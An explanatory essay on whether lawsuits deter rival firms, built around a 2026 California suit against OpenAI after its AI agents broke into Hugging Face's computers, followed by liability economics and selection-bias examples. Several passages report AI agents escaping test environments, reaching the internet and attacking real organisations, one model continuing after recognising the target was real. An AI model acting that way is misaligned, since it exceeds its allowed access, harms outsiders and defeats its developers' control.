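# Whether lawsuits against firms after harms deter risk-taking by their rivals, including AI labs

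## How a lawsuit against one firm could affect its rivals

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, because its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction) broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic, Google and Meta build similar agents. In response to the suit, they might take more care, carry on as before, or say less in public about their own accidents.

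Governments and private citizens have long sued banks, polluters and manufacturers after a harm, partly to compensate the victims and partly in the hope of deterring other firms. Researchers have looked for this deterrent effect mostly among banks, listed companies and industrial plants, because AI companies have faced serious suits for only a few years.

### Basic terms

Ex post liability makes a firm pay or change its conduct after a harm has happened, through a lawsuit or a penalty, while rules that apply beforehand bind the firm whether or not anyone gets hurt. Europe uses both. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, an Axios article, describes the EU's AI Act, under which regulators can fine a company for failing to disclose certain AI interactions, and a separate directive, due to take effect in December 2026, that will make it easier for people to claim compensation for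 harm from defective AI software. Liability can be strict, meaning a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, or based on negligence, meaning it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law.

Specific deterrence is the effect that punishing a firm has on its own later conduct, as when a chemical company pays a fine for a spill and then replaces its valves. General deterrence is the effect on other firms, as when the managers of a plant downriver that has spilled nothing read about the fine and replace their valves too.

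In any given lawsuit, a peer firm, or rival, is a firm in the same line of business as the defendant that is not being sued. Four days before California sued OpenAI, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). Anthropic is a peer of OpenAI in the state's case and a co-defendant in the nonprofits' case, so a later change in its conduct could be a response to either one.

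Risk-taking means making choices that raise the chance or size of harm to others. A bank takes risk when it lends a lot relative to its owners' money. An AI lab takes risk when it tests a model's hacking skills on a machine connected to the internet, or releases the model before the safeguards are ready.

Selective enforcement means suing or penalising only some of the firms that an enforcer could pursue, for reasons that may relate to their conduct, size or visibility. OpenAI has accused California of this, with its spokesman telling NPR that the state's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic have all acknowledged break-ins by their own models, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). But OpenAI's agent reached the internet through a previously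 unknown software flaw, whereas at Anthropic and Meta a configuration error had left the connection open, as Pardesi and Dey explain in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). California's choice of OpenAI does not by itself show whether the state acted because of the company's conduct or its fame.

A rival's exposure is how open it is to the same kind of suit, for instance because it answers to the same enforcer or engages in the same conduct. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September 2026 that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Anthropic's exposure is therefore high. A developer abroad that ran the same tests, but had no office or customers in California, would be much less exposed to a suit from Bonta.

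### Who can bring what

A civil suit is a claim that one party brings against another in court, for money or for an order. Injured people, companies, nonprofits and governments can all bring one if a law gives them the right to sue. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), nonprofits rely on a statute that California also uses in its own case. They ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

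Many civil suits end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays or promises changes and the plaintiff drops the claim. The court then usually does not decide whether the conduct was unlawful, so rivals may learn what the defendant paid but not what the law requires.

In a regulator's enforcement action, a public agency with legal power over the conduct can demand documents and, depending on its powers, fine the firm, order changes or go to court. Victims may complain to the agency but cannot bring the action themselves. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, work in a similar way but generally need a judge to impose a penalty. Their actions tend to proceed in stages. Less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, 15 states demanded answers from the company, as the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads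 Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California then opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, a compulsory demand for evidence, before it sued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Rivals could read about each stage as it happened, so the filing date is a poor guide to when they first felt threatened.

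A plaintiff can bring a civil suit for public nuisance by arguing that the defendant is unreasonably interfering with something the public shares, such as safety or clean water. In California the harm must affect a community or a considerable number of people (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Public officials bring most of these claims, and a private person can normally do so only after suffering a different kind of injury from everyone else. The usual remedy is an order to end the nuisance, so the claim suits an enforcer who cares more about stopping a continuing danger than about winning compensation for a past accident.

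### Three questions that people confuse

A firm may respond to liability law by taking more care, even if nobody has yet used that law against it. Calo, for example, told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing, as it has done in computer security.

There is some evidence that legal action changes the behavior of the firm it targets. In 2025 California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's actions after a suit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), but this was his impression after a conversation with the company. The evidence is better for polluters. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, which gave hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act, found that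 a facility's own experience of penalties was an important influence on compliance.

California's case against OpenAI raises the question of whether a suit changes firms that nobody sued, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta. This is separate from whether a suit changes the firm it targets and whether liability law makes firms careful in general. An injunction may transform OpenAI and bind nobody else. Liability law may have made every lab careful years ago, in which case one more suit adds nothing. A suit could also ruin its target, leaving no later conduct to reform, and still badly frighten its rivals. Punishing one firm does affect others in at least some settings. In *Punish One, Teach a Hundred*, D'Acunto, Weber and Xie found that Chinese firms cut back on loan guarantees after the authorities punished a state-owned firm in the same place for fraudulent guarantees.

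### How a suit can reach a rival

The most familiar way a lawsuit could affect rivals is by making their managers think they are more likely to be sued next. A manager who thought enforcement was lax now has reason to think otherwise, and precautions that seemed too expensive last year may seem worth the money. The size of this effect depends on what the manager believed before. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) reports a survey of 233 American firms in several industries about severe penalties against other companies. Most of the firms already complied with the law for other reasons, and the paper concludes that for them such news served mainly as reassurance that compliance was not foolish and as a reminder to check existing routines. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004), which draws on earlier interviews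 with managers in electroplating and chemicals, similarly found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any single case. These answers may understate fear, because managers have an obvious motive to describe themselves as compliant. They also come from industries that had been inspected for decades. Because AI labs lack that history, a first big suit may change their expectations more than a fiftieth would change a chemical plant's.

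An enforcer can also warn firms without suing any of them. In August 2025, after reports of sexually inappropriate exchanges between chatbots and children, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies and warned that they would hold companies accountable, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*.

A suit can also show what a court or agency considers unacceptable. This matters most under negligence, where the dispute is over what a reasonable firm would have done. Calo pointed out that norms for reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, so a judgment that a particular test set-up was careless would give every lab an example to compare with its own. A complaint is much less informative because it contains only the plaintiff's view, but a security team at another lab can still read California's allegation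 that OpenAI used a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" and check its own.

A lawsuit against one firm may put pressure on rivals that have not been sued, through their insurers, investors and staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times, describes insurers who had grown wary of AI developers because of enormous damage awards against young technology firms. OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Insurers are also writing broad AI exclusions into ordinary policies and selling separate AI cover, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers reward caution if they charge careless labs more. If they refuse to cover AI, a lab gains nothing by showing them that it is careful, but it has its own money at stake, which is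 also a reason for caution. However, a firm that cannot pay for the full harm it causes is judgment-proof, and the threat of damages gives it no reason to avoid the part it cannot pay for. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry.

Anthropic also warned investors that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies that sell shares tend to list as many risks as their lawyers can identify, so this is weak evidence that the fear changes anything inside the firm. Lawsuits can also put personal pressure on staff. The Florida Attorney General's Office has sued both OpenAI and its chief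 executive, Sam Altman, over harm to users. Executives at other firms may ask whether they could be sued too, and whether their directors' and officers' insurance, which companies usually buy to pay senior managers' legal costs and settlements, would cover an AI claim.

The last route does not require a lawsuit, because an accident can itself reveal a hazard that the rival did not know it had. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, once it saw signs that its model had reached the internet. Among 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic published the findings on July 30 and urged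 other labs to carry out similar reviews.

All this happened more than three months before California sued. Anthropic learned from the accident and from OpenAI's report of it, and would have done so without any lawsuit. Much of the difference between Anthropic's test procedures in June and those in December therefore can't be attributed to the suit. A general fear of liability may have helped prompt the review, but that would be an effect of existing law, not of this suit. It is harder to separate learning about a hazard from responding to a lawsuit when the suit reveals new facts. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher figure than the company had published, according to NPR. Rivals can learn about the hazard from that number, even though it came out through a lawsuit.

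### How a suit can fail or backfire

A rival may decide that a lawsuit doesn't apply to it because it is a different sort of company, and a company that wants to feel safe can usually find some difference. Anthropic already made this kind of argument in its July report. It wrote that its models had used access left open by mistake and had not broken out, and it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. The distinction has some merit, and a firm that really lacks the hazard has no reason to change. But Anthropic also reported that one older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, which the mistaken access does not explain.

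The rival may also consider the enforcer's workload. A suit against a company as rich as OpenAI could occupy a state's lawyers for years, and a lab that had a similar incident and heard nothing from the state might conclude that it is unlikely to be sued. That conclusion is weaker when private plaintiffs can also sue. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, suggested to Axios that firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general".

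Competition can also discourage caution. Rivals have a reason to improve their safeguards if customers leave OpenAI because they no longer trust its safeguards, but not to slow their releases if customers are leaving because OpenAI slowed its own to satisfy a court.

A lawsuit could also lead rivals to disclose less. NPR notes that California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, some of them voluntary. A rival's lawyers may therefore advise against publishing the next incident, or even against looking for it. Keeping quiet is tempting because these break-ins can be hard to spot from outside. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not detected the activity. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures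 raise concerns over US national security*. Saying little has its own legal risks, since California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. Still, a fall in reported accidents after a suit could mean fewer accidents or fewer reports, and a count of public reports cannot show which.

Finally, a firm may give up useful work or take excessive precautions for fear of liability, which economists call over-deterrence. The risk is greater than usual here because the harm came from testing. Labs run hacking tests to find out what a model can do before releasing it, and Anthropic calls these tests a critical step in releasing models safely. A lab that responded to California's suit by isolating its test machines properly would be doing what the state wants. If it ran fewer tests instead, it would be less likely to be sued over testing but would know less about the models it released.

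## What economic theory predicts

Economists usually treat the threat of a lawsuit as a price that a firm may have to pay for doing harm. This approach owes much to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people break the law when doing so offers a better expected return than other uses of their time and money. Raising either the chance of conviction or the size of the punishment makes an offence less attractive. For someone indifferent to risk, only the chance multiplied by the size matters, so a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters as well as a certain fine of $100. Becker noted that people with judicial experience tended to think the chance of conviction mattered more than the severity of the punishment, which in his model is true only of offenders who like risk. If it is true of firms, suing more of them would deter harm more effectively than winning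 larger sums from a few.

### When a firm buys a safeguard

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory for accidents. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls a precaution efficient if it costs less than the fall in the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would do. A firm that always paid for the harm it caused would make the same calculation and buy every efficient precaution. But victims do not always sue, and they do not always win. A firm that expects to pay only some of the time buys a precaution if

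cost of the precaution < fall in risk × payment × chance of paying.

Suppose an AI lab can spend $10 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 0.5% (these numbers are invented). The safeguard would prevent $15 million of expected harm, so the lab ought to buy it. But if the lab thinks it has a 40% chance of having to pay for the harm after an accident, the safeguard is worth only $6 million to it, and it won't buy it. It will buy the safeguard only if it thinks that chance is above two thirds, since two thirds of $15 million is $10 million.

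Courts could make up for the missing suits by awarding more than the harm in the cases they hear. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for deterrence, missing suits are ordinarily the only good reason to make a defendant pay more than the harm it caused. At a 40% chance of paying, an award of $2.5 billion for the $1 billion accident would restore the full $15 million incentive. But the multiplier has to match the real chance of paying. If that chance were 70%, the same award would make the safeguard worth about $26 million to the lab, which would then spend far more on precautions than was justified by the harm they prevented.

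All this assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a lab that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it removes the lab's whole 2% risk of paying instead of 1.5 points of it. The safeguard is then worth up to $20 million to the lab, so the lab buys it if it thinks the chance of having to pay after a harm is above one half. If Ryan Calo is right that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, this lower threshold probably applies to them.

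Negligence has two drawbacks. First, a lab that has bought the safeguard ignores the remaining 0.5% risk, which costs other people an expected $5 million. It will therefore run a hacking test worth $12 million to it, even though the safeguard and the remaining risk together cost $15 million. Second, a lab may not know what a court will accept. Shavell shows that when courts make mistakes in judging care, firms may take more care than is worthwhile, to leave themselves a margin. AI safety standards are still unsettled, so this could plausibly over-deter labs.

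### What a rival learns from someone else's suit

A suit against one lab changes this calculation for another by changing the second lab's estimate of its own chance of paying. A Beta distribution is a convenient model of this estimate because it works like a tally of past accidents. A rival with a Beta(2,3) belief puts its chance of paying at 0.4, as if it had seen five accidents and the company responsible had paid after two of them. Each successful suit against a peer adds one to both the accidents and the payments in the tally.

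| Successful suits against peers | Rival's estimate of its chance of paying | Value of the safeguard to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | $6.0m |
| 1 | 0.50 | $7.5m |
| 2 | 0.57 | $8.6m |
| 3 | 0.63 | $9.4m |
| 4 | 0.67 | $10.0m |
| 5 | 0.70 | $10.5m |

Under strict liability, the rival is indifferent about buying the safeguard after the fourth suit and buys it after the fifth. A researcher who compared its conduct before and after any of the first four suits would find no effect, even though each suit had brought it closer to buying. The response would look more gradual if the rival had several precautions to choose from. After the first suit, for example, it would buy a safeguard that did the same job for $7 million.

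A dismissal adds a case in which nobody paid to the rival's tally. If it comes before any successful suit, the rival's estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.33. The estimate passes two thirds only when the tally has more than two payments for every non-payment, so each dismissal cancels two successful suits. A rival that has seen one dismissal therefore buys the safeguard only after the seventh successful suit. A dismissal after the fifth success would lower the estimate to 0.64, below two thirds, and a lab that had to pay for the safeguard again every year would then drop it.

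An accident that leads to no suit should count in the same way. Suppose California wins against OpenAI but nobody ever collects anything over the break-ins that Google, Meta and Anthropic have acknowledged. A lab that gave all four incidents the same weight would lower its estimate from 0.4 to 0.33. It might well weight them differently, because the incidents differed and the nonprofits' suit against several labs is still open. But one conspicuous suit could reassure rivals if the firms responsible for similar accidents paid nothing.

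Victims have no particular reason to bring the suits that rivals would learn from. In Shavell's example, a harm of 100 is certain unless the injurer takes a precaution costing 1, which cuts the probability to 1%. If suing costs 200, the victim won't sue, although the credible threat of a suit would cut society's total expected costs from 100 to 4. Suits can also be common where they deter little. About half of American tort suits (civil claims for injury outside a contract) concern car accidents, and Shavell suspects that they do little for road safety because drivers already fear injury and criminal charges. The number of suits in an industry is therefore a poor measure of how much they deter.

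The rival can also try to lower its chance of paying by hiding its accidents. Suppose that spending $5 million on secrecy would halve that chance. At an estimate of 0.7, the rival's expected cost, including any remaining liability, is $14 million if it does nothing, $13.5 million with the safeguard and $12 million with secrecy. With these numbers, secrecy beats doing nothing once the estimate passes 0.5, which takes two successful suits, and it beats the safeguard at every estimate below 1. More suits would therefore make this lab more secretive but no safer, unless concealment carried a heavy penalty.

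### Firms that cannot pay

Now suppose that the lab could raise only $600 million. It would lose $600 million in a $1 billion accident and the victims would bear the rest, so the safeguard can save it at most 1.5% of $600 million, or $9 million. Under strict liability, the lab will not spend $10 million on the safeguard even if it is certain that it would be sued and lose, so more suits against its peers would not change its decision.

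This is the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. He shows that under strict liability a firm with very few assets takes no care, and that above that level care rises with the firm's assets. A negligence rule reduces the problem, because a firm that takes reasonable care avoids all liability. Under negligence, the safeguard would be worth up to $12 million to the $600 million lab, which would buy it if it put its chance of having to pay damages above five sixths. Starting from the same belief, the lab would reach that threshold after fourteen successful suits.

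Insurance can help, because an insurer that has promised to cover $1 billion could lose all of it. At a 0.7 chance of paying, a fair premium would be $14 million without the safeguard and $3.5 million with it, so the lab would save $10.5 million in premiums by spending $10 million on the safeguard. But this works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is there. Otherwise it charges the same premium either way, and a fully insured lab has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one with its own $600 million at stake.

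Firms with few assets also have little reason to insure. Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on other people. In the example, the $600 million lab expects to lose $8.4 million if it stays careless and uninsured, but would spend $13.5 million on the safeguard and full insurance, so it would insure only if it were very averse to risk or the law required it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and reduce care when they cannot. Requiring a minimum level of assets instead can shut out poorer firms whose activity would have been worthwhile.

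### Racing against other labs

The cost of a safeguard can depend on what competitors do. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and delays a release, and a lab that delays alone loses another $4 million in profit as customers go elsewhere. If every lab delays, nobody loses customers. A lab that puts its chance of paying damages at 0.7 values the safeguard at $10.5 million, so it will install it for $10 million if the other labs do, but not for $14 million alone. The same labs, with the same beliefs, could therefore all install the safeguard or all go without. The lost customers are mostly a gain to other labs, so the safeguard is worth its cost to society in either case.

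An order that binds only the defendant does nothing to solve this problem, and a suit that frightens only one rival may fail for the same reason, but one that persuades all the labs at once could work. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) worry about the reverse, that one company's irresponsible practices could weaken the others' incentives to be careful.

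Competition can favour care when customers can see how risky a product is, because they pay less for a dangerous one. Shavell shows that firms then take the right amount of care even without liability. At best, this protects a lab's own users. Market pressure gives a lab much less reason to protect outsiders, and Hugging Face was harmed as an outsider rather than as a customer of OpenAI.

### Applying the theory to AI

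The model has an obvious gap when applied to AI. Some people fear accidents so large that no company could pay for them, or that no court would be left to hear the case. The chance of paying for such an accident is zero, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies no reason to guard against it, however many suits over smaller accidents have succeeded. Managers would still want to avoid it for their own sake, but the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, that they would not weigh everyone else's lives as heavily as their own.

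Weil proposes making AI labs pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes harm that a court can compensate but that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the worse outcome. In his example, the odds that a system kills a million people are one in 10,000, and the odds that it wipes out humanity are one in a million. The jury would estimate the expected harm from such risks and add it to the awards in cases where someone can still sue. Awards would be highest where preventing the smaller accident would also have helped prevent the larger one. Weil would also hold labs strictly liable for training and deploying advanced systems, as the law already does for abnormally dangerous activities.

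The awards would have to be large. A one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people is an expected loss of 100 lives, or $1 billion at about $10 million a life, the figure the podcast's host gives for American regulators. But the lab pays only if a lesser accident happens first. If careless work leads to a lesser accident 2% of the time, as in the example above, each award has to be $50 billion for the lab to expect to pay $1 billion. That is 50 times the harm done and about five times the largest insurance policy that Weil thinks is now available. If lesser accidents followed 10% of the time, $10 billion would be enough. The proposal therefore works best if lesser accidents are likely to come before a catastrophe, and may fail if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

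Current American law is also an obstacle. Weil acknowledges that courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits their ratio to ordinary damages. When the host asked whether juries could do such a calculation, Weil answered that they can be inaccurate as long as they aren't systematically biased, because a lab is deterred by the payment it expects on average. That seems right for a lab that can pay any award, but a lab that can't will pay at most what it owns, so the payment it expects will be lower than the average award.

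Van der Merwe and colleagues expect less of tort law in general. Their article, written two years before the Hugging Face break-in, imagines a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during testing. The worm then escapes through a flaw in the test environment. They think the company could be liable under existing negligence law. But they point out that a final judgment can take years or decades, that most claims settle before courts can develop the law, and that judges sometimes limit liability just because it is enormous. If forced to choose, they would probably pick regulation over tort law, but they would use tort law until regulation exists and to supplement it afterwards. Weil agrees that regulation has a place, but he doesn't want it to displace lawsuits, because he thinks labs know far more than governments about how to make their systems safe.

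Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, says the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, the labs' better knowledge of the risk favours liability, while the size of the possible harm favours regulation. A rule could make the $600 million lab adopt the safeguard when no lawsuit would, but only if the regulator knew which safeguard to require. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

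Insurers might supply some of the knowledge that regulators lack. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard, the tendency of insured firms to take less care. He finds the most potential where a firm's incentive to take care is already weakened, for example because it couldn't pay for the harm, is racing for market share or has overconfident founders. He describes the leading AI companies as having all three problems. He finds less potential for small risks and for harm to a product's own users, where market pressure already gives firms some reason to take care.

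Trout does not expect insurers to realise this potential on their own. Critics have documented insurers who underpriced risks to win business, or who encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. He recommends a narrow legal requirement that the few major developers insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in such a requirement, though his argument does not depend on his employment. The scheme depends on insurers being able to tell careful labs from careless ones, which nobody has much experience of doing.

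*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a different effect, in which liability changes how much business there is to protect. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, and safety training reduces the cost of accidents. In the main version, the firms bear those costs, and higher fines increase safety spending and reduce profits. In an appendix, the supplier is also liable, and the effect of higher fines can be positive or negative.

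In Tsoy's model, safety spending rises and falls with the product of two quantities. The first is the most a customer would pay for a unit, minus the costs that safety training cannot remove. The second is the accident cost that training can reduce. If these are 50 cents and 2 cents, the product is 100. New liability that adds 1 cent of unavoidable cost and 2 cents of avoidable cost raises the product to 49 × 4, or 196, and spending rises. New liability that adds 10 cents of unavoidable cost and only 0.2 cents of avoidable cost lowers the product to 40 × 2.2, or 88, and spending falls because the firms sell less, so each safety improvement pays off over fewer sales. Moving existing liability from the firms to the supplier changes only the fee that the supplier charges.

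In Tsoy's model, liability makes AI less safe only when it falls mostly on accidents a company could not have prevented. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, so this is not a general finding about liability. But it does suggest that the grounds of a suit matter. Rivals that see a judgment over a specific lapse, such as a badly isolated test machine, learn of a cost they can avoid. A judgment that made labs pay for whatever their users did with an AI model might mostly make the business smaller.

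### Predictions that evidence could contradict

If this theory is right, several successful suits should change rivals more than one does, although each should add less than the one before. The number needed depends on how much experience the rival already has. A firm that based its belief on 50 past cases, 20 of which ended in payment, would also start at 0.4 but would need 41 successful suits to pass two thirds. A newcomer whose starting belief carried the weight of a single case would pass it after one successful suit. AI labs have seen few cases and should be closer to the newcomer. If several plaintiffs won large sums from AI companies and no rival improved its safeguards, either the labs were very far from the threshold or they don't reason this way.

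Rivals should also respond more when they could face a similar suit. A lab that gave each suit against a peer half the usual weight, because it did somewhat different work or answered to a different enforcer, would respond only after nine successful suits instead of five. A lab that saw no connection would never respond. If firms that could not face a similar suit changed their conduct as much as firms that could, fear of being sued would be a less likely cause than something else, such as news of the hazard.

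Firms with little to lose should respond weakly or not at all when a peer is sued, especially under strict liability. If poorly funded firms became as careful as rich ones after such a suit, their managers probably feared losing something other than the firm's money. The model treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but the people who run it have their own savings and careers. Shavell suggested that extending liability to those who control a firm, or threatening them with prison, could influence decisions that damages against the firm cannot.

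## Why the firms that get sued are a misleading sample

One way to test these predictions is to collect lawsuits and measure how much risk firms took before and after them, but the firms in that sample differ from the ones left out. To be sued, a firm has to take a risk, the risk has to cause harm, and somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the firm and decide to sue. The two sides then settle or go to trial. Firms drop out at every stage of this process.

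### Risks that come to nothing

Suppose a country has 1,000 risky banks and 4,000 safe ones. In a bust, 20% of the risky banks and 5% of the safe ones fail, so 200 of each fail. A researcher who looked only at failed banks would conclude that half the industry was risky, when only a fifth was. The sample leaves out the 800 risky banks that survived and includes 200 safe banks that were unlucky.

This distortion varies with the economy, so it can mislead a study of change over time in a way that a constant distortion mostly would not. In the recovery, 1% of the risky banks and 0.5% of the safe ones fail, so 10 of the 30 failed banks are risky. The risky share of failures has dropped from a half to a third, even though no bank has changed its conduct. If the government had sued some directors in the meantime, the suits would appear to have deterred risk-taking.

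Now suppose lawsuits do deter risk-taking, and half of the risky banks become safe before the next bust. At the same failure rates as in the first bust, 100 of the 500 remaining risky banks fail, as do 225 of the 4,500 safe ones.

| Period | Risky banks in the industry | Risky failures | Safe failures | Risky share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bust | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Recovery, with no change in conduct | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
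| Second bust, after suits halve the number of risky banks | 500 | 100 | 225 | 31% |

A real effect and no effect therefore look nearly the same. Comparing one bust with another would help if the two were equally severe, which this example only assumes. It is better to measure risk at all 5,000 banks, whether or not they fail. Researchers can often do this because banks file regular accounts, but they seldom can for conduct that firms keep private.

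### Harm that nobody traces

Accounting fraud, unlike a bank failure, can stay hidden for years. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, to estimate how much fraud comes to light. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors betting on a fall in share prices and the new auditors all had reason to search those clients' books. The researchers counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001, when managers could not have expected this scrutiny. On the two measures best suited to the test, frauds came to light about a third as often at companies with other auditors as at former Andersen clients. If both groups committed fraud equally often, ordinary scrutiny finds about a third of it.

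Before the collapse, Andersen's clients did not look significantly more fraudulent than other companies on any of eight measures, which supports that assumption. The one-third figure is still an upper limit, because the extra scrutiny may have missed some frauds at Andersen's clients, and the scandal probably made auditors elsewhere more alert too. Either would mean that ordinary scrutiny finds less than a third of frauds.

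The number of known accidents can fall after a suit just because firms hide more, but it can also stay the same while conduct improves. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year and outsiders learn of 30. After a suit, accidents fall to 60, but reporters and regulators now pay more attention and learn of half of them. The count is still 30, so a researcher relying on it would miss a 40% drop in accidents. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) gives the example of a division head who reports few breaches of a company's code of conduct. The low number doesn't necessarily show how good the monitoring is.

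### How enforcers choose

Once the authorities know about a problem, they still have to decide whether to act. In *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, Kedia and Rajgopal (2011) studied how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the accounts of American listed companies, makes this choice. Of the 331 companies they found that had lowered their reported profits between January 1997 and June 2002 to correct irregularities, only 23% faced SEC enforcement. The SEC was more likely to act in counties near its offices and where the corrections had attracted more press coverage, and the companies it pursued were larger than the rest.

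The SEC has practical reasons for these preferences. Staff regard travel as a significant cost, and they hear more about companies nearby. Press coverage can supply evidence, and it makes inaction embarrassing. Politics may also play a part. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) summarises research suggesting that the SEC is more lenient toward large employers than toward their peers. A researcher who treated SEC cases as a fair sample of misconduct would therefore overestimate misconduct near SEC offices and among companies in the news, and underestimate it among large employers.

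Private plaintiffs choose different cases than the SEC does. *The road not taken* examines 354 company-years of accounting misreporting that the SEC had investigated and that had probably also led to a shareholder settlement. The SEC tended to act where the misstatements were larger and had lasted longer, but the cases it dropped brought larger private settlements. It also dropped more cases when its backlog was longer, and shareholders seemed to pick courts where they expected to recover more. Studies of SEC cases will therefore make the typical offence look worse than it was, and studies of private suits will over-represent cases that pay well.

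Suppose that the agency responsible for failed banks in the imaginary country sues the directors of 40% of failed risky banks and 10% of failed safe banks. After the first bust, it sues the directors of 80 risky banks and 20 safe ones. Risky banks make up 20% of the industry, 50% of the failures and 80% of the lawsuits. In the United States, the FDIC is selective too. Koch and Okamura (2019) found in *Why does the FDIC sue?* that the failed banks whose directors it sued differed from other failed banks well before they failed.

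Comparing the firms an enforcer sued with the firms it spared is a risky way to judge a suit's effects. *The road not taken* reports that operating performance and analyst coverage fell more at companies the SEC had sanctioned than at companies it had let go. But the two groups' trends already differed before the sanctions, so the paper does not claim that the sanctions caused the difference.

### Which disputes reach trial

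Most suits never produce a verdict. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that do are neither a random nor a representative sample of all disputes. In their model, each case lies somewhere on a line, and the legal standard is a point on it. The plaintiff wins if the defendant's conduct falls on the wrong side of that point. Both sides know the standard, but each makes some error in judging where the case lies. They go to trial if

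plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning − defendant's estimate of the same chance > (cost of trial − cost of settling) ÷ damages.

Suppose that $1 million is at stake and that a trial would cost the two sides $300,000 more in total than a settlement. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly at the legal standard, it estimates a 50% chance. If the defendant places the case one standard error further in its own favour, it estimates 16%, and the 34-point gap leads to a trial. If both estimates shift two standard errors in the defendant's favour, the chances fall to about 2% and 0.1%, and the parties settle even though they disagree about the facts as much as before. The cases that go to trial therefore tend to be close ones. Priest and Klein predicted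 that, when both sides have equal stakes, plaintiffs would tend toward winning half of trials whatever the law required.

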